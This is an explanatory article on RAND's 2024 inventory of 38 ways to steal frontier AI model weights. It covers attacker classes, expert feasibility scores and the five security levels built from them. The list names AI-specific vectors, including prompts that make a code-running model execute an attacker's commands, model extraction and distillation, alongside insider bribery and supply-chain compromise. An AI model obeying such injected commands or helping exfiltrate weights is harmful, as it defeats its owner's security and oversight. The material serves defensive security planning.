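# Attack vector inventories for AI model weights: the listed ways to steal a model and the security levels built on them

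## What is an attack vector inventory for model weights?

An attack vector inventory for model weights is a published list of the ways someone could steal a trained AI model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its owner's involvement. Each entry is an attack vector, meaning one distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as tricking an employee out of a password, exploiting a software flaw or breaking into a data centre. A real theft would usually combine several vectors. For example, an attacker might use a stolen password to enter an office network, then exploit a software flaw to get from there to the servers.

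The main inventory is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American policy research organisation. The report lists 38 vectors in nine categories, rates how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker, and draws on the ratings to set out five security levels. Security teams at AI companies can check their defences against the list. Policymakers can use it to ask a company more specific questions than whether its models are safe.

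### Why the weights are worth stealing

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers over a massive body of data until the network predicts well, and the final values are the weights. (RAND also counts the biases, a second kind of number that training adjusts.) The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time, take up terabytes of storage, but they are still data that someone can copy. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, an article on an early version of RAND's report, Jason Clinton, head of information security at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that he spent almost half of his time thinking about how to protect the file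 that holds the weights.

Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both figures from 2024. It estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief working on a small scale would probably pay more per token, but nowhere near the cost of training.

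Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the network layout that its designers chose before training, and computing power to run the model. Neither is much of an obstacle. The computing power costs little compared with what the owner spent, and RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. An attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the stolen file.

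Theft also removes the owner's control over how the model is used. Most customers reach a frontier model through an API, an online interface on which the company can monitor requests and refuse some of them. Someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines avoids these controls and can train the model further for purposes the owner would not allow. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare stolen weights, which can be used immediately without further research, with a stolen training technique, which is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

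Once a model's weights leak, no one can take them back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited Meta's Llama, whose weights leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024.

### Why RAND chose the weights

An AI company's secrets also include its source code, training data, architectures and researchers' know-how. RAND started with the weights partly because they are the product of so much computing power, data and improvement in method. Anyone who wants to reproduce a frontier model has to assemble all three, unless they steal the weights.

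The other reason is that the weights are easier to guard than most of what surrounds them. Many engineers and researchers need to know a model's architecture, and it is small enough for one person to memorize. Companies often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had sole control of it. The weights, by contrast, are bulky. Moving a single terabyte over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, which gives a watchful defender some time to notice. Staff use the weights constantly, but few of them need to read the actual numbers, so a company can put an interface in front of the file that lets people run the model but not copy it.

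Some people doubt that weights need this kind of protection. In a policy brief quoted by VentureBeat, researchers at Stanford and Princeton, including Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, argued that models with openly available weights have large benefits, and that there is only limited evidence that they add to the risk from closed models or older technologies. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to worry because capable weights were already free to download. Sella Nevo, the lead author at RAND, replied that he was not worried about current models. He thought it plausible that models would matter for national security within two years, and did not think companies were on track to protect them by then.

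Much of the dispute over open models is about which models deserve guarding, and RAND's list does not settle that question. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and notes that there is no point in protecting copies of a model once its developer has published it. The ways to steal a model that a company keeps private are the same whoever is right.

### The 2024 report and its scope

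Nevo wrote the report with four RAND colleagues (Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley) and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs. Their interim version in 2023 listed 40 vectors, which they cut to 38 for the final one. The report's timing had to do with the policy frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to publish in 2023. These frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, often by stating which attackers the model should be safe from. RAND objected that they had no concrete security plans behind them, so two companies could promise the same thing and mean very different defences.

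Interviews were a primary source, alongside academic papers, security firms' reports, government documents and press accounts. RAND interviewed 32 experts: 8 senior security staff and 6 other senior staff at frontier AI companies, 6 government information security specialists, 6 security experts from industry, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and 2 specialists in insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access. Nearly half were working at the time for the companies whose defences RAND was studying. They gave RAND knowledge that would have been hard to find elsewhere, and may also have given it the companies' view of what is practical.

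The report has four products, each building on the one before. RAND first sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. It then listed the attack vectors and, with the experts' help, scored each vector's feasibility for each class from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Finally, it defined five security levels, one per class, and gave an example set of measures that should roughly meet each level.

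RAND deliberately limited its scope to the theft, copying or mimicry of frontier models' weights. Mimicry includes attempts to rebuild the model, or something close to it, from its answers without access to the weights file. RAND left out tampering with a model, disabling it, misusing it through ordinary customer access, and limiting the damage after a theft. It addressed its recommendations to AI companies, not governments. Throughout, it assumed that the models are large and that customers need them online nearly all the time, which rules out simply disconnecting everything. For state attackers, RAND mostly had in mind a foreign country working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government were willing to use its powers against it at home.

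### The five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. They describe operations and not organisations, so the same intelligence agency can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged from 2024:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they have beforehand |
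|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access |
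| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access from decades of work, as well as state resources |

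Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it, so an OC4 operation can do whatever a criminal syndicate can and can also use an insider. RAND presents the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and tells readers to rely on the figures and treat the titles as examples.

The budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Each budget covers only a single operation, not the tools and footholds a state may have spent decades building, so an OC4 attacker can do far more with 10 million dollars than a newcomer could.

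The two classes of state operation differ as much in frequency as in budget. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so these are almost routine. They reserve OC5 for the handful of targets they want most. A company's claim to be secure against "nation states" is therefore vague unless it specifies which class it means.

OC3 is an awkward class because it includes both a group of ten professional hackers and a single disgruntled employee. A member of the research team with no hacking skills and no budget would look like an OC1 attacker if not for their access. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. RAND concedes that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in funding, skill, numbers and access, and it advises companies to adjust when the threat they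 have in mind does not fit.

### The five security levels

Each security level states which class of attacker a system should be able to stop:

- **SL1:** the system can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2:** it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- **SL3:** it can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3).
- **SL4:** it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
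- **SL5:** one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5).

None of the five security levels guarantees protection. RAND expects the defence to hold more often than not at levels up to SL4, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the defence would hold. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

A security level describes how well a model is protected, not how dangerous it is. RAND leaves it to companies and whoever oversees them to decide which models need SL3 and which need SL5, and gives them a common scale for stating their decisions.

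Two documents from 2026 build on this scheme and take their vocabulary from the 2024 report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extend it to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Their list of 44 vectors mostly repeats the earlier one. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, repeat the description of the OC5 attacker almost word for word, but they want to protect models and the research behind them against tampering and disruption as well as theft. The rest of this account is organized around the 2024 report's list of 38 vectors.

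## Which routes to the weights are listed, and how are they grouped?

RAND's inventory lists 38 attack vectors, many of which involve no hacking. It includes a vector only if it directly helps an attacker reach the weights, gain access to them or take them. It leaves out other parts of an operation, such as scouting the target beforehand. It also leaves out secretly adding bad examples to a model's training data, which is unlikely to lead to theft.

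Most security professionals will recognise most of the entries. RAND included the ordinary ones partly for readers new to information security. It also found that some senior experts did not know about certain tools or assumed they could not work, especially those of well-resourced states.

### The 38 vectors

The names below are RAND's, slightly shortened.

| Category | Vector | What the attacker does |
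|---|---|---|
| **Running unauthorized code** (4) | Exploiting flaws that have a patch | Attacks software that the company has not updated, through a flaw the vendor has already fixed |
| | Exploiting reported but not fully patched flaws | Uses a known flaw that the vendor has not fixed, or has fixed only in part |
| | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Finds or buys a flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet mitigated (a zero-day) |
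| | Direct access to zero-days at scale | Draws on a large supply of zero-days, for example through a law that makes people report flaws to the state first |
| **Compromising existing credentials** (4) | Social engineering | Tricks staff into giving up a credential (a password, key or anything else that proves identity), often with a fake email |
| | Password brute-forcing and cracking | Guesses passwords by machine, starting with common and leaked ones |
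| | Exploiting exposed credentials | Picks up passwords or keys that someone left in view, such as in published code |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | Uses a first foothold to collect credentials with wider permissions |
| **Undermining the access control system itself** (4) | Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | Breaks the encryption or login scheme to read secrets or forge credentials |
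| | Intentional backdoors | Uses a weakness that someone deliberately built into an algorithm, protocol or product that controls access |
| | Code vulnerabilities | Exploits a programming error in the software that controls access |
| | Access to secret material undermining a protocol | Steals a secret on which many systems rely, such as the key a software vendor uses to sign its code |
| **Bypassing the primary security system altogether** (3) | Incorrect configuration or policy implementation | Finds data that a wrong setting or an unenforced rule has left open |
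| | Additional, less secure copies | Takes a backup, working copy or leftover file with weaker protection than the original |
| | Alternative, less secure access schemes | Gets in through a neglected side entrance, such as a password-reset procedure or an old login protocol |
| **AI-specific attack vectors** (5) | Existing vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack | Exploits flaws in the software and hardware that the company uses to build and run models |
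| | Intentional machine-learning supply chain compromise | Tampers with AI chips, AI software packages or other AI supplies before the company uses them |
| | Prompt-triggered code execution | Writes an input that makes a model with the ability to run code run the attacker's commands |
| | Model extraction | Works out some or all of the weights from the model's answers to many queries |
| | Model distillation | Trains another model on the answers so that it acquires similar abilities |
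| **Nontrivial access to data or networks** (3) | Digital access to air-gapped networks | Gets code into, or data out of, a network with no outside connection, for instance on an infected USB stick |
| | Side-channel attacks | Infers secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use, sound or radio emissions |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Listens to conversations, plants microphones or taps cables |
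| **Unauthorized physical access to systems** (7) | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Breaks in, poses as a cleaner or technician, or retrieves discarded hardware |
| | Malicious placement of portable devices | Leaves a rigged USB stick or similar device for someone at the company to plug in |
| | Physical access to devices in other locations | Gets hold of a laptop or phone in a home, hotel or airport |
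| | Evasion of physical access control systems | Disables or deceives cameras, alarms or electronic locks |
| | Penetration of physical hardware security | Defeats the protection inside a device, for example by drilling into a chip or freezing its memory |
| | Armed break-in | Sends trained agents who may drug or attack the guards |
| | Military takeover | Seizes the site by military force |
| **Supply chain attacks** (3) | Services and equipment the organization uses | Compromises a product the company depends on, from chat software to air conditioning |
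| | Code and infrastructure in the codebase | Gets in through outside software that the company builds into its own, such as an open-source library |
| | Vendors with access to information | Breaks into a contractor or service provider that can see the company's data |
| **Human intelligence** (5) | Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades someone to help, perhaps under a false identity |
| | Extortion | Threatens someone, or their family, until they help |
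| | Candidate placement | Trains agents and helps them win sensitive jobs at the company |
| | Organizational leverage attacks | Uses an investment, a partnership or legal pressure to make the company give access |
| | Organizationally approved access | Gets access with the agreement of some or all of the company's leaders, perhaps for payment |

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints the list but includes the alternative access schemes twice and omits the theft of secret material, so its 38 lines contain only 37 different vectors. Later copies are therefore worth checking against the original.

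### How a vector got on to the list

For each candidate vector, RAND looked for evidence that someone had used the method successfully against a real digital system. A vector could qualify in any of three ways:

- RAND found evidence of successful use in the real world.
- Most of the experts who commented on the vector considered it nascent but likely. Several of the AI-specific vectors qualified this way.
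- Several experts testified that real cases existed but that the evidence was not public. This applied to a small number of advanced methods that some states use.

The vast majority of the vectors have been used in real attacks, mostly on banks, governments, software firms and power plants. These attacks show that the methods work, but not that anyone has stolen a frontier model with them. In a few cases, RAND had no direct evidence and cited a similar case instead. Its support for model extraction includes COMP-128-1, an early mobile-phone algorithm whose secret key an attacker could recover through repeated use, even though its designers had tried to prevent this. A phone key is far smaller than the weights of a language model. For military takeover, RAND cites the soldiers who broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup, though they were acting inside their own country,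 not seizing a site abroad.

The bar for inclusion is fairly low, which makes sense for a list of things to check. RAND uses separate feasibility scores to estimate how likely a given attacker is to succeed.

Accepting testimony about secret cases is harder to defend, because readers cannot check it and RAND's appendix does not mark which vectors relied on it. But a list drawn only from public cases would be biased towards the methods of attackers who get caught. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

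RAND's test also doesn't specify where one vector ends and the next begins, and the entries vary widely in scope. "Services and equipment the organization uses" covers computer chips, operating systems, printers, video-conferencing software and the wiring in the walls, while "Malicious placement of portable devices" is largely about USB sticks in car parks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used stricter criteria for their own list, including whether a vector needed different defences from the others and whether security professionals could clearly tell it apart. The 2024 report states no such rule, so its total of 38 depends partly on how finely RAND divided the vectors.

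### What the nine categories have in common

RAND said in 2024 that it had divided the vectors into nine categories "primarily for readability". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept the same nine, explain that some categories group vectors by target (such as access control), some by method (such as human intelligence) and some by the access an attacker needs (such as nontrivial access to data or networks).

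The other categories can be sorted in the same way, though not always neatly. Running code and compromising credentials are methods. The AI-specific and supply chain categories are mostly defined by their targets, which are the AI systems themselves and the company's suppliers. Physical access is a kind of access, and RAND notes that it could be a subcategory of nontrivial access.

When a list groups some attacks by method and others by target, one attack can fit two categories. Suppose an attacker exploits a programming error in the software that checks employees' logins. This could be classified by method as running unauthorized code, or by target as an attack on the access control system, which is where RAND lists it. Two analysts sorting the same incidents could easily get different totals for each category.

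Overlap between categories matters less in a checklist than it would in statistics. A security team that checks its login software under two categories loses a little time, whereas a gap between categories could let an attacker steal the weights. RAND also wanted the list to be clear to people outside the security industry, which is one reason it did not adopt an existing scheme such as ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

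### Where the categories overlap

Running unauthorized code overlaps with almost all the other vectors. RAND defines it as making a device carry out commands from an attacker instead of its legitimate owner. This includes attacks that add no new code and instead misuse software already on the machine. Attackers run code to steal credentials, subvert access controls and compromise suppliers. Many of the other vectors are ways of getting code to run, such as a deceptive email, a planted USB stick or a poisoned software library. RAND describes even the evasion of electronic locks and cameras as much the same activity, directed at a particular kind of system.

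Supply chain attacks appear in three of RAND's nine categories. They have their own category, and tampering with AI supplies is also listed among the AI-specific vectors. RAND lists it separately because it may require more knowledge of machine learning and less skill at finding software flaws, since AI infrastructure is often poorly secured. The third category is access control, which includes deliberate backdoors in access control products. These overlap heavily with supply chain attacks, and RAND illustrates both with Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in the devices it sold.

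Insiders are spread even more widely across the list, because it is organized by route rather than by type of attacker. The human intelligence category covers only people who help an attacker on purpose, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat. RAND puts accidental harm by staff elsewhere. An employee who falls for a fake email comes under social engineering, one who publishes a password by mistake comes under exposed credentials, and one who leaves a database open comes under incorrect configuration. A hostile employee could also use many of the vectors that outsiders use, from a better starting position. A company that wants to know how exposed it is to its own staff therefore has to go through the whole table. The experts broadly agreed that this exposure was a significant risk and deserved a lot of effort.

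A single operation can use vectors from several categories. RAND's appendix lists Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme with malicious software, under three of them. The software used at least four zero-days. According to press reports, a mechanic carried it into the plant on a USB device, which RAND lists under physical access. To get the mechanic inside, the attackers reportedly set up several front companies and attacked five vendors, which RAND lists under supply chain attacks.

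### Why strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another

RAND observes that vectors from separate categories can often act as independent paths to the weights. It gives the example of a system that is comprehensively secured, except that a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere. An attacker can take that copy without getting past the guards, encryption and monitoring around the original.

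Suppose an attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. If the company spends heavily on the first route and cuts its chance of success to 5%, the overall chance falls only to 1 − (0.95 × 0.5), or 52.5%. Further spending on the first route cannot bring the total below 50%, because the second route is still open.

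If a theft requires three steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds one time in eight, and making any one step harder protects the entire route. A security team therefore needs to know which vectors are steps on the same route and which belong to separate routes. Counting the vectors it has dealt with is not enough, because a company with good defences against 30 of the 38 could still lose its weights if one of the other eight leads to an unguarded copy.

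Unguarded copies are easy to create. RAND mentions backups, local copies that research teams make for their own work, and checkpoints, the versions of a model that engineers save during training. Researchers sometimes forget to delete temporary copies, so nobody knows they exist. Other organizations have lost data through unguarded copies. Attackers got into backups of Uber's user databases, which the company kept in a separate, less secure environment. A thief took a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held copies of personal records on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel.

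The size of the weights gives less protection here. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data to the public through an access token, a digital pass to stored files, that covered far more data than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations with passwords and keys in them. Exposure is not the same as theft, but the exposed data was several times the size of a model of a few terabytes, and no one had to defeat a security system to reach it.

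Model extraction and distillation can also bypass most of a company's defences, because the attacker sends queries through the same interface as paying customers. Data centre locks and staff vetting don't prevent this. RAND gives these attacks as further examples of independent paths.

RAND says only that vectors "can often" be independent, and some defences do work against several routes at once. Authorizing fewer employees to access the weights leaves fewer people to bribe and fewer accounts worth stealing for an outsider who wants to pose as an employee. Keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems removes stray copies, and RAND calls it a prerequisite for many other controls.

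## How is each route rated for each class of attacker?

No company can close 38 routes at once, so it helps to know which attackers can use which. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report, gave every vector five feasibility scores, one for each class of attacker. That makes 190 scores in all. Each runs from 1 to 5 and stands for a range of probability:

| Score | Chance that the attack succeeds |
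|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | More than 80% |

The percentages combine the judgements of a few dozen experts, gathered over several rounds. They are not measurements, and they can look more exact than they are.

### How the researchers arrived at the scores

The 32 experts RAND had interviewed first estimated feasibility on the five-point scale. (The report's conclusion gives the number as 31 and doesn't explain the difference.) The researchers turned these estimates into tentative scores, showed them to the experts in later rounds and asked what they would change. Finally, the researchers held workshops where the experts discussed the scores in person and gave more feedback.

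Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. An expert who left a score alone may therefore have agreed with it or had no opinion. The table does not show how many people commented on each score, and some scores may rest on only a few people's views. Showing people a tentative score also tends to pull their own estimates towards it.

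Some experts answered with ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so the researchers could not take the mean. Instead, they weighed the feedback and chose a whole number near the middle, which they call a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. Another team with the same interview notes might well have set some scores a point higher or lower. A single number also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A score of 3 could mean that everyone put the chance at about half, or that some experts thought the attack nearly impossible and others thought it nearly certain.

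The researchers overruled experts when evidence directly contradicted them. For example, they would overrule an expert who claimed that a class of attacker could not use a vector that several attackers in that class had already used. The rule is reasonable, but it probably raises scores more often than it lowers them, because a few documented attacks are enough to show that a vector is possible, while a lack of them does not show that it is difficult.

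### What a score means

Each score estimates the chance that a single operation by a given class of attacker can successfully carry out the vector in the real world. RAND gave the experts this definition along with several important conditions.

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only widely available protections, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. Such a company keeps its data in a cloud provider's data centres, logs access to sensitive files, requires a second proof of identity besides a password and gives new staff basic security training. RAND considers these protections insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. A company that has invested heavily in security should face lower odds of theft through many of the vectors.

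The one exception is a vector that consists of defeating a particular defence, where the experts had to assume that the defence was in place. When scoring the penetration of hardware security, for example, they assumed that the company had some. As a result, two scores in the same column may refer to companies with slightly different protection.

An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if it doesn't complete the theft. For example, RAND would not count a software flaw that let an attacker run code on a random company device with no useful permissions, but would count the same flaw if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that the company has an 80% chance of losing its model. If a theft took four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the attacker would complete all four only about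 41% of the time.

The probability also covers whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of doing so if the theft required it. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as much as inability. Military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5, although some of the states in these classes have large armies. A war could quickly raise those scores without any change in the states' capabilities.

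Each score refers to whichever attacker in the class would be best at that vector. This matters most for OC3, which includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. An insider may be better placed for one vector and a syndicate for another, so the OC3 column describes a combination that few real operations would match. In the note under the table, the score instead refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the class. The first definition is the safer guide because it is the one the researchers gave the experts.

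### A sample of the scores

These eight vectors from the table that Nevo and colleagues compiled show how differently the scores can rise from one class to the next:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration or policy implementation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
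| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Social engineering is feasible for almost any attacker. The experts gave an amateur with a few days and $1,000 a 40–60% chance of making useful progress with it, and a lone professional a 60–80% chance. Money makes much less difference to an attacker's chances of exploiting an incorrect configuration, because the company must have made a mistake, and a larger attack budget doesn't make that more likely.

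Other vectors depend heavily on the attacker's resources. Bribery is rated 1 for a single professional but 4 for a criminal syndicate, which has up to $1 million to spend on the operation and months to find someone who will accept a bribe. Candidate placement stays at 1 for all three non-state classes, because training agents and getting them hired requires an organization that can wait for results. RAND considers it one of a group of vectors likely to be feasible only for states. Model extraction reaches only 3, even for a top-priority operation by a leading state.

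Across all 38 vectors, the number with a score of 4 or 5 (a better than 60% chance) is:

- 0 for OC1
- 2 for OC2
- 13 for OC3
- 18 for OC4
- 29 for OC5

A lone professional is likely to succeed with only two vectors, social engineering and attacks on software that the company has not updated. The number of vectors likely to succeed rises by 11 from OC2 to OC3 and by 11 again from OC4 to OC5, the two steps where the budget grows a hundredfold. Part of the first increase comes from adding insiders, who start with access that no outsider has.

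These totals are only a rough guide, because some vectors matter far more than others. But they do show that attackers in a higher class are better at familiar methods and can also use new ones. Against the average company, as RAND defines it, an OC5 operation has a better than 80% chance of success on 20 of the 38 vectors.

### How repetition changes a low score

Each score describes a single operation. RAND notes that a class of attacker likely to make many attempts has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most for OC4, because the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

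An attack with a 2% chance of success per operation would score 1. The chance that 100 independent operations all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

The lowest band is so wide that the score alone is a poor guide to the risk from repeated attempts. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per operation and one with a 20% chance would both score 1. The first would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts less than 10% of the time, while the second would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time.

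The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent, which is doubtful when they all target the same company. Suppose that only one company in ten has the weakness an attack needs, and that the attack works 20% of the time against a company that has it. A single operation against a randomly chosen company still has a 2% chance of success. But 100 operations against one company have only about a 10% chance that any succeeds, because nine companies in ten don't have the weakness.

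Failed attempts can also alert the company, which may then fix the weakness or watch more closely. But attackers learn from their failures, and companies keep changing their software, which creates new flaws. For one company facing 100 attempts at this attack, the real chance that at least one succeeds is probably between 2% and 87%, and the scores are not enough to narrow that range.

A state is also unlikely to direct 100 operations at one company in a year, because its operations are spread across all its targets. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. An AI company would normally face a small share of such a total, though several states might target it at once. Repetition matters less for OC5, because even the most advanced states rarely mount operations on that scale.

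### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

The experts disagreed relatively little about ordinary digital attacks, which cover the first four of the nine categories: running code, stealing credentials, undermining access control and bypassing the main security system. The exception was direct access to zero-days at scale, on which they had many different opinions.

Opinions varied widely on the categories of nontrivial access, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which together contain 18 of the 38 vectors. Side-channel attacks were especially contentious. RAND points out that these subjects lie outside digital security, get less attention from academics or involve methods that only a few attackers use.

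Most experts agreed that nobody could be very sure how feasible the five AI-specific vectors were, either then or in the future. RAND thought this should be a major concern for anyone who wants assurance that a model is secure. The scores do not reflect this uncertainty. Prompt-triggered code execution, for example, scores 4 for OC3, OC4 and OC5, the same as many vectors that security teams have dealt with for decades.

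The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. This is to be expected, since companies regularly face amateurs and criminals and can learn from what they do, while state operations are secret and the people who know most about them often cannot talk about them. A company planning for criminals can therefore rely on the table more than one planning for a foreign intelligence service.

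Some of the disagreement may have come from gaps RAND found in security professionals' knowledge of attack tools. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Someone who doesn't know that such cables are sold will probably score the placement of portable devices too low.

### Why the scores may be too low

RAND thought it prudent to assume that its assessments might underestimate the threat. One reason is that it expects some attack vectors, particularly those of state attackers, to be unknown to the experts it interviewed, so the interviews could not produce scores for them. Its appendix has many examples of states that developed a new kind of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered it.

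Another reason is that public cases leave out the attackers who never get caught. According to RAND, most hacking groups of the advanced kind that states run go undetected for years. The interviews with national security experts correct for some of this, but outsiders can't tell how much.

Experts may also be misled by the common method of estimating what an attack would cost to mount from scratch. For example, someone might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code remotely through a flaw in the Chrome browser, but a state that already maintains a stock of such tools pays far less for each additional use. The definitions of OC4 and OC5 allow for existing infrastructure, but an expert thinking in terms of market prices could still have scored a state too low.

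The scores describe feasibility in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues put an asterisk beside seven vectors whose nature they thought could change very rapidly. Five are the AI-specific vectors, and the other two are social engineering and password cracking, which are among the oldest methods on the list. Advances in AI since 2024 could affect all seven, and some vectors without an asterisk.

Some of the scores are probably too high for a well-defended AI company facing a typical member of an attacker class, because they assume a weakly defended company and the most capable attacker in each class, and they count partial progress as success. RAND's reasons for caution apply most to the scores for states, where the experts disagreed most and the public record is thinnest. They apply less to the scores for amateurs and ordinary criminals, whose methods defenders see all the time.

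### How much evidence lies behind the scores

RAND collected hundreds of real cases showing that the methods work, but these can't establish how often they work, because victims and attackers seldom publicize failed attempts. The experts could use the cases to justify scoring a vector above 1, but choosing between a 3 and a 4 was largely a matter of judgement.

Most of the cases also involve other kinds of target. RAND's list of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security includes American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. RAND also cites an American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US critical infrastructure. These examples strongly support the view that states can get into well-protected organizations, which makes the high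 scores for OC5 easy to believe, at least for vectors that mainly require getting inside.

The closest comparisons to an AI company are the technology firms. In Operation Aurora, attackers used targeted fake emails to get at the trade secrets of leading American companies, including Google. A hacking group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft, which described the group's access as limited. Source code is much easier to carry off than terabytes of weights, so these cases support the scores for getting close to valuable files better than they support any estimate of a complete theft.

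RAND had counted only one or two leaks of model weights by 2024, far too few to test 190 scores. The lack of known thefts could mean that frontier companies are hard to steal from, that few capable attackers have tried, or that some have succeeded without anyone noticing. State hackers can go undetected for a long time, so the lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that the scores for OC4 and OC5 are too high.

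The companies probably have better information, including records of intrusions they stopped. Politicians have started to ask them about their defences. In a letter to AI companies, Senator Banks's office (2026) described model weights as an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party. The office asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, what insider weaknesses the leading companies share, and whether the company believes it can robustly secure its weights. It requested written answers by 26 May 2026. The answers would show how confident the companies are, but checking the scores would also require figures on how many attempts each company had detected, which vectors the attackers used and how far they got.

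## How does a rating become a security requirement?

RAND used its feasibility scores to assign each defence to a security level. For each attack vector, it found the lowest class of attacker with a score above 1 and placed the defences against that vector in the security level with the same number as that class. A score of 1 means at most a 20% chance of success, so a defence becomes necessary once an attacker's chance exceeds 20%.

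Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Candidate placement first scores above 1 at OC4, so measures against it start at SL4. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, and the measures usually get stricter at higher levels. The requirements are advisory. RAND says its benchmarks for each level are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

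### What the rule leaves to judgment

The rule determines the security level at which measures against a vector begin, but not what they are or how strict they should be. RAND gathered possible measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its interviews. It then revised each benchmark over several rounds of consultation and looked for reasonable compromises where experts disagreed.

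The scores can show that attackers exploit old software, but nobody could use them to calculate the security levels' update deadlines. At SL1, a company updates its work devices within two weeks, or within a month in difficult cases. At SL2, it has 7 days for personal devices and 21 days for production systems. At SL3, those deadlines shorten to 2 and 7 days for critical updates.

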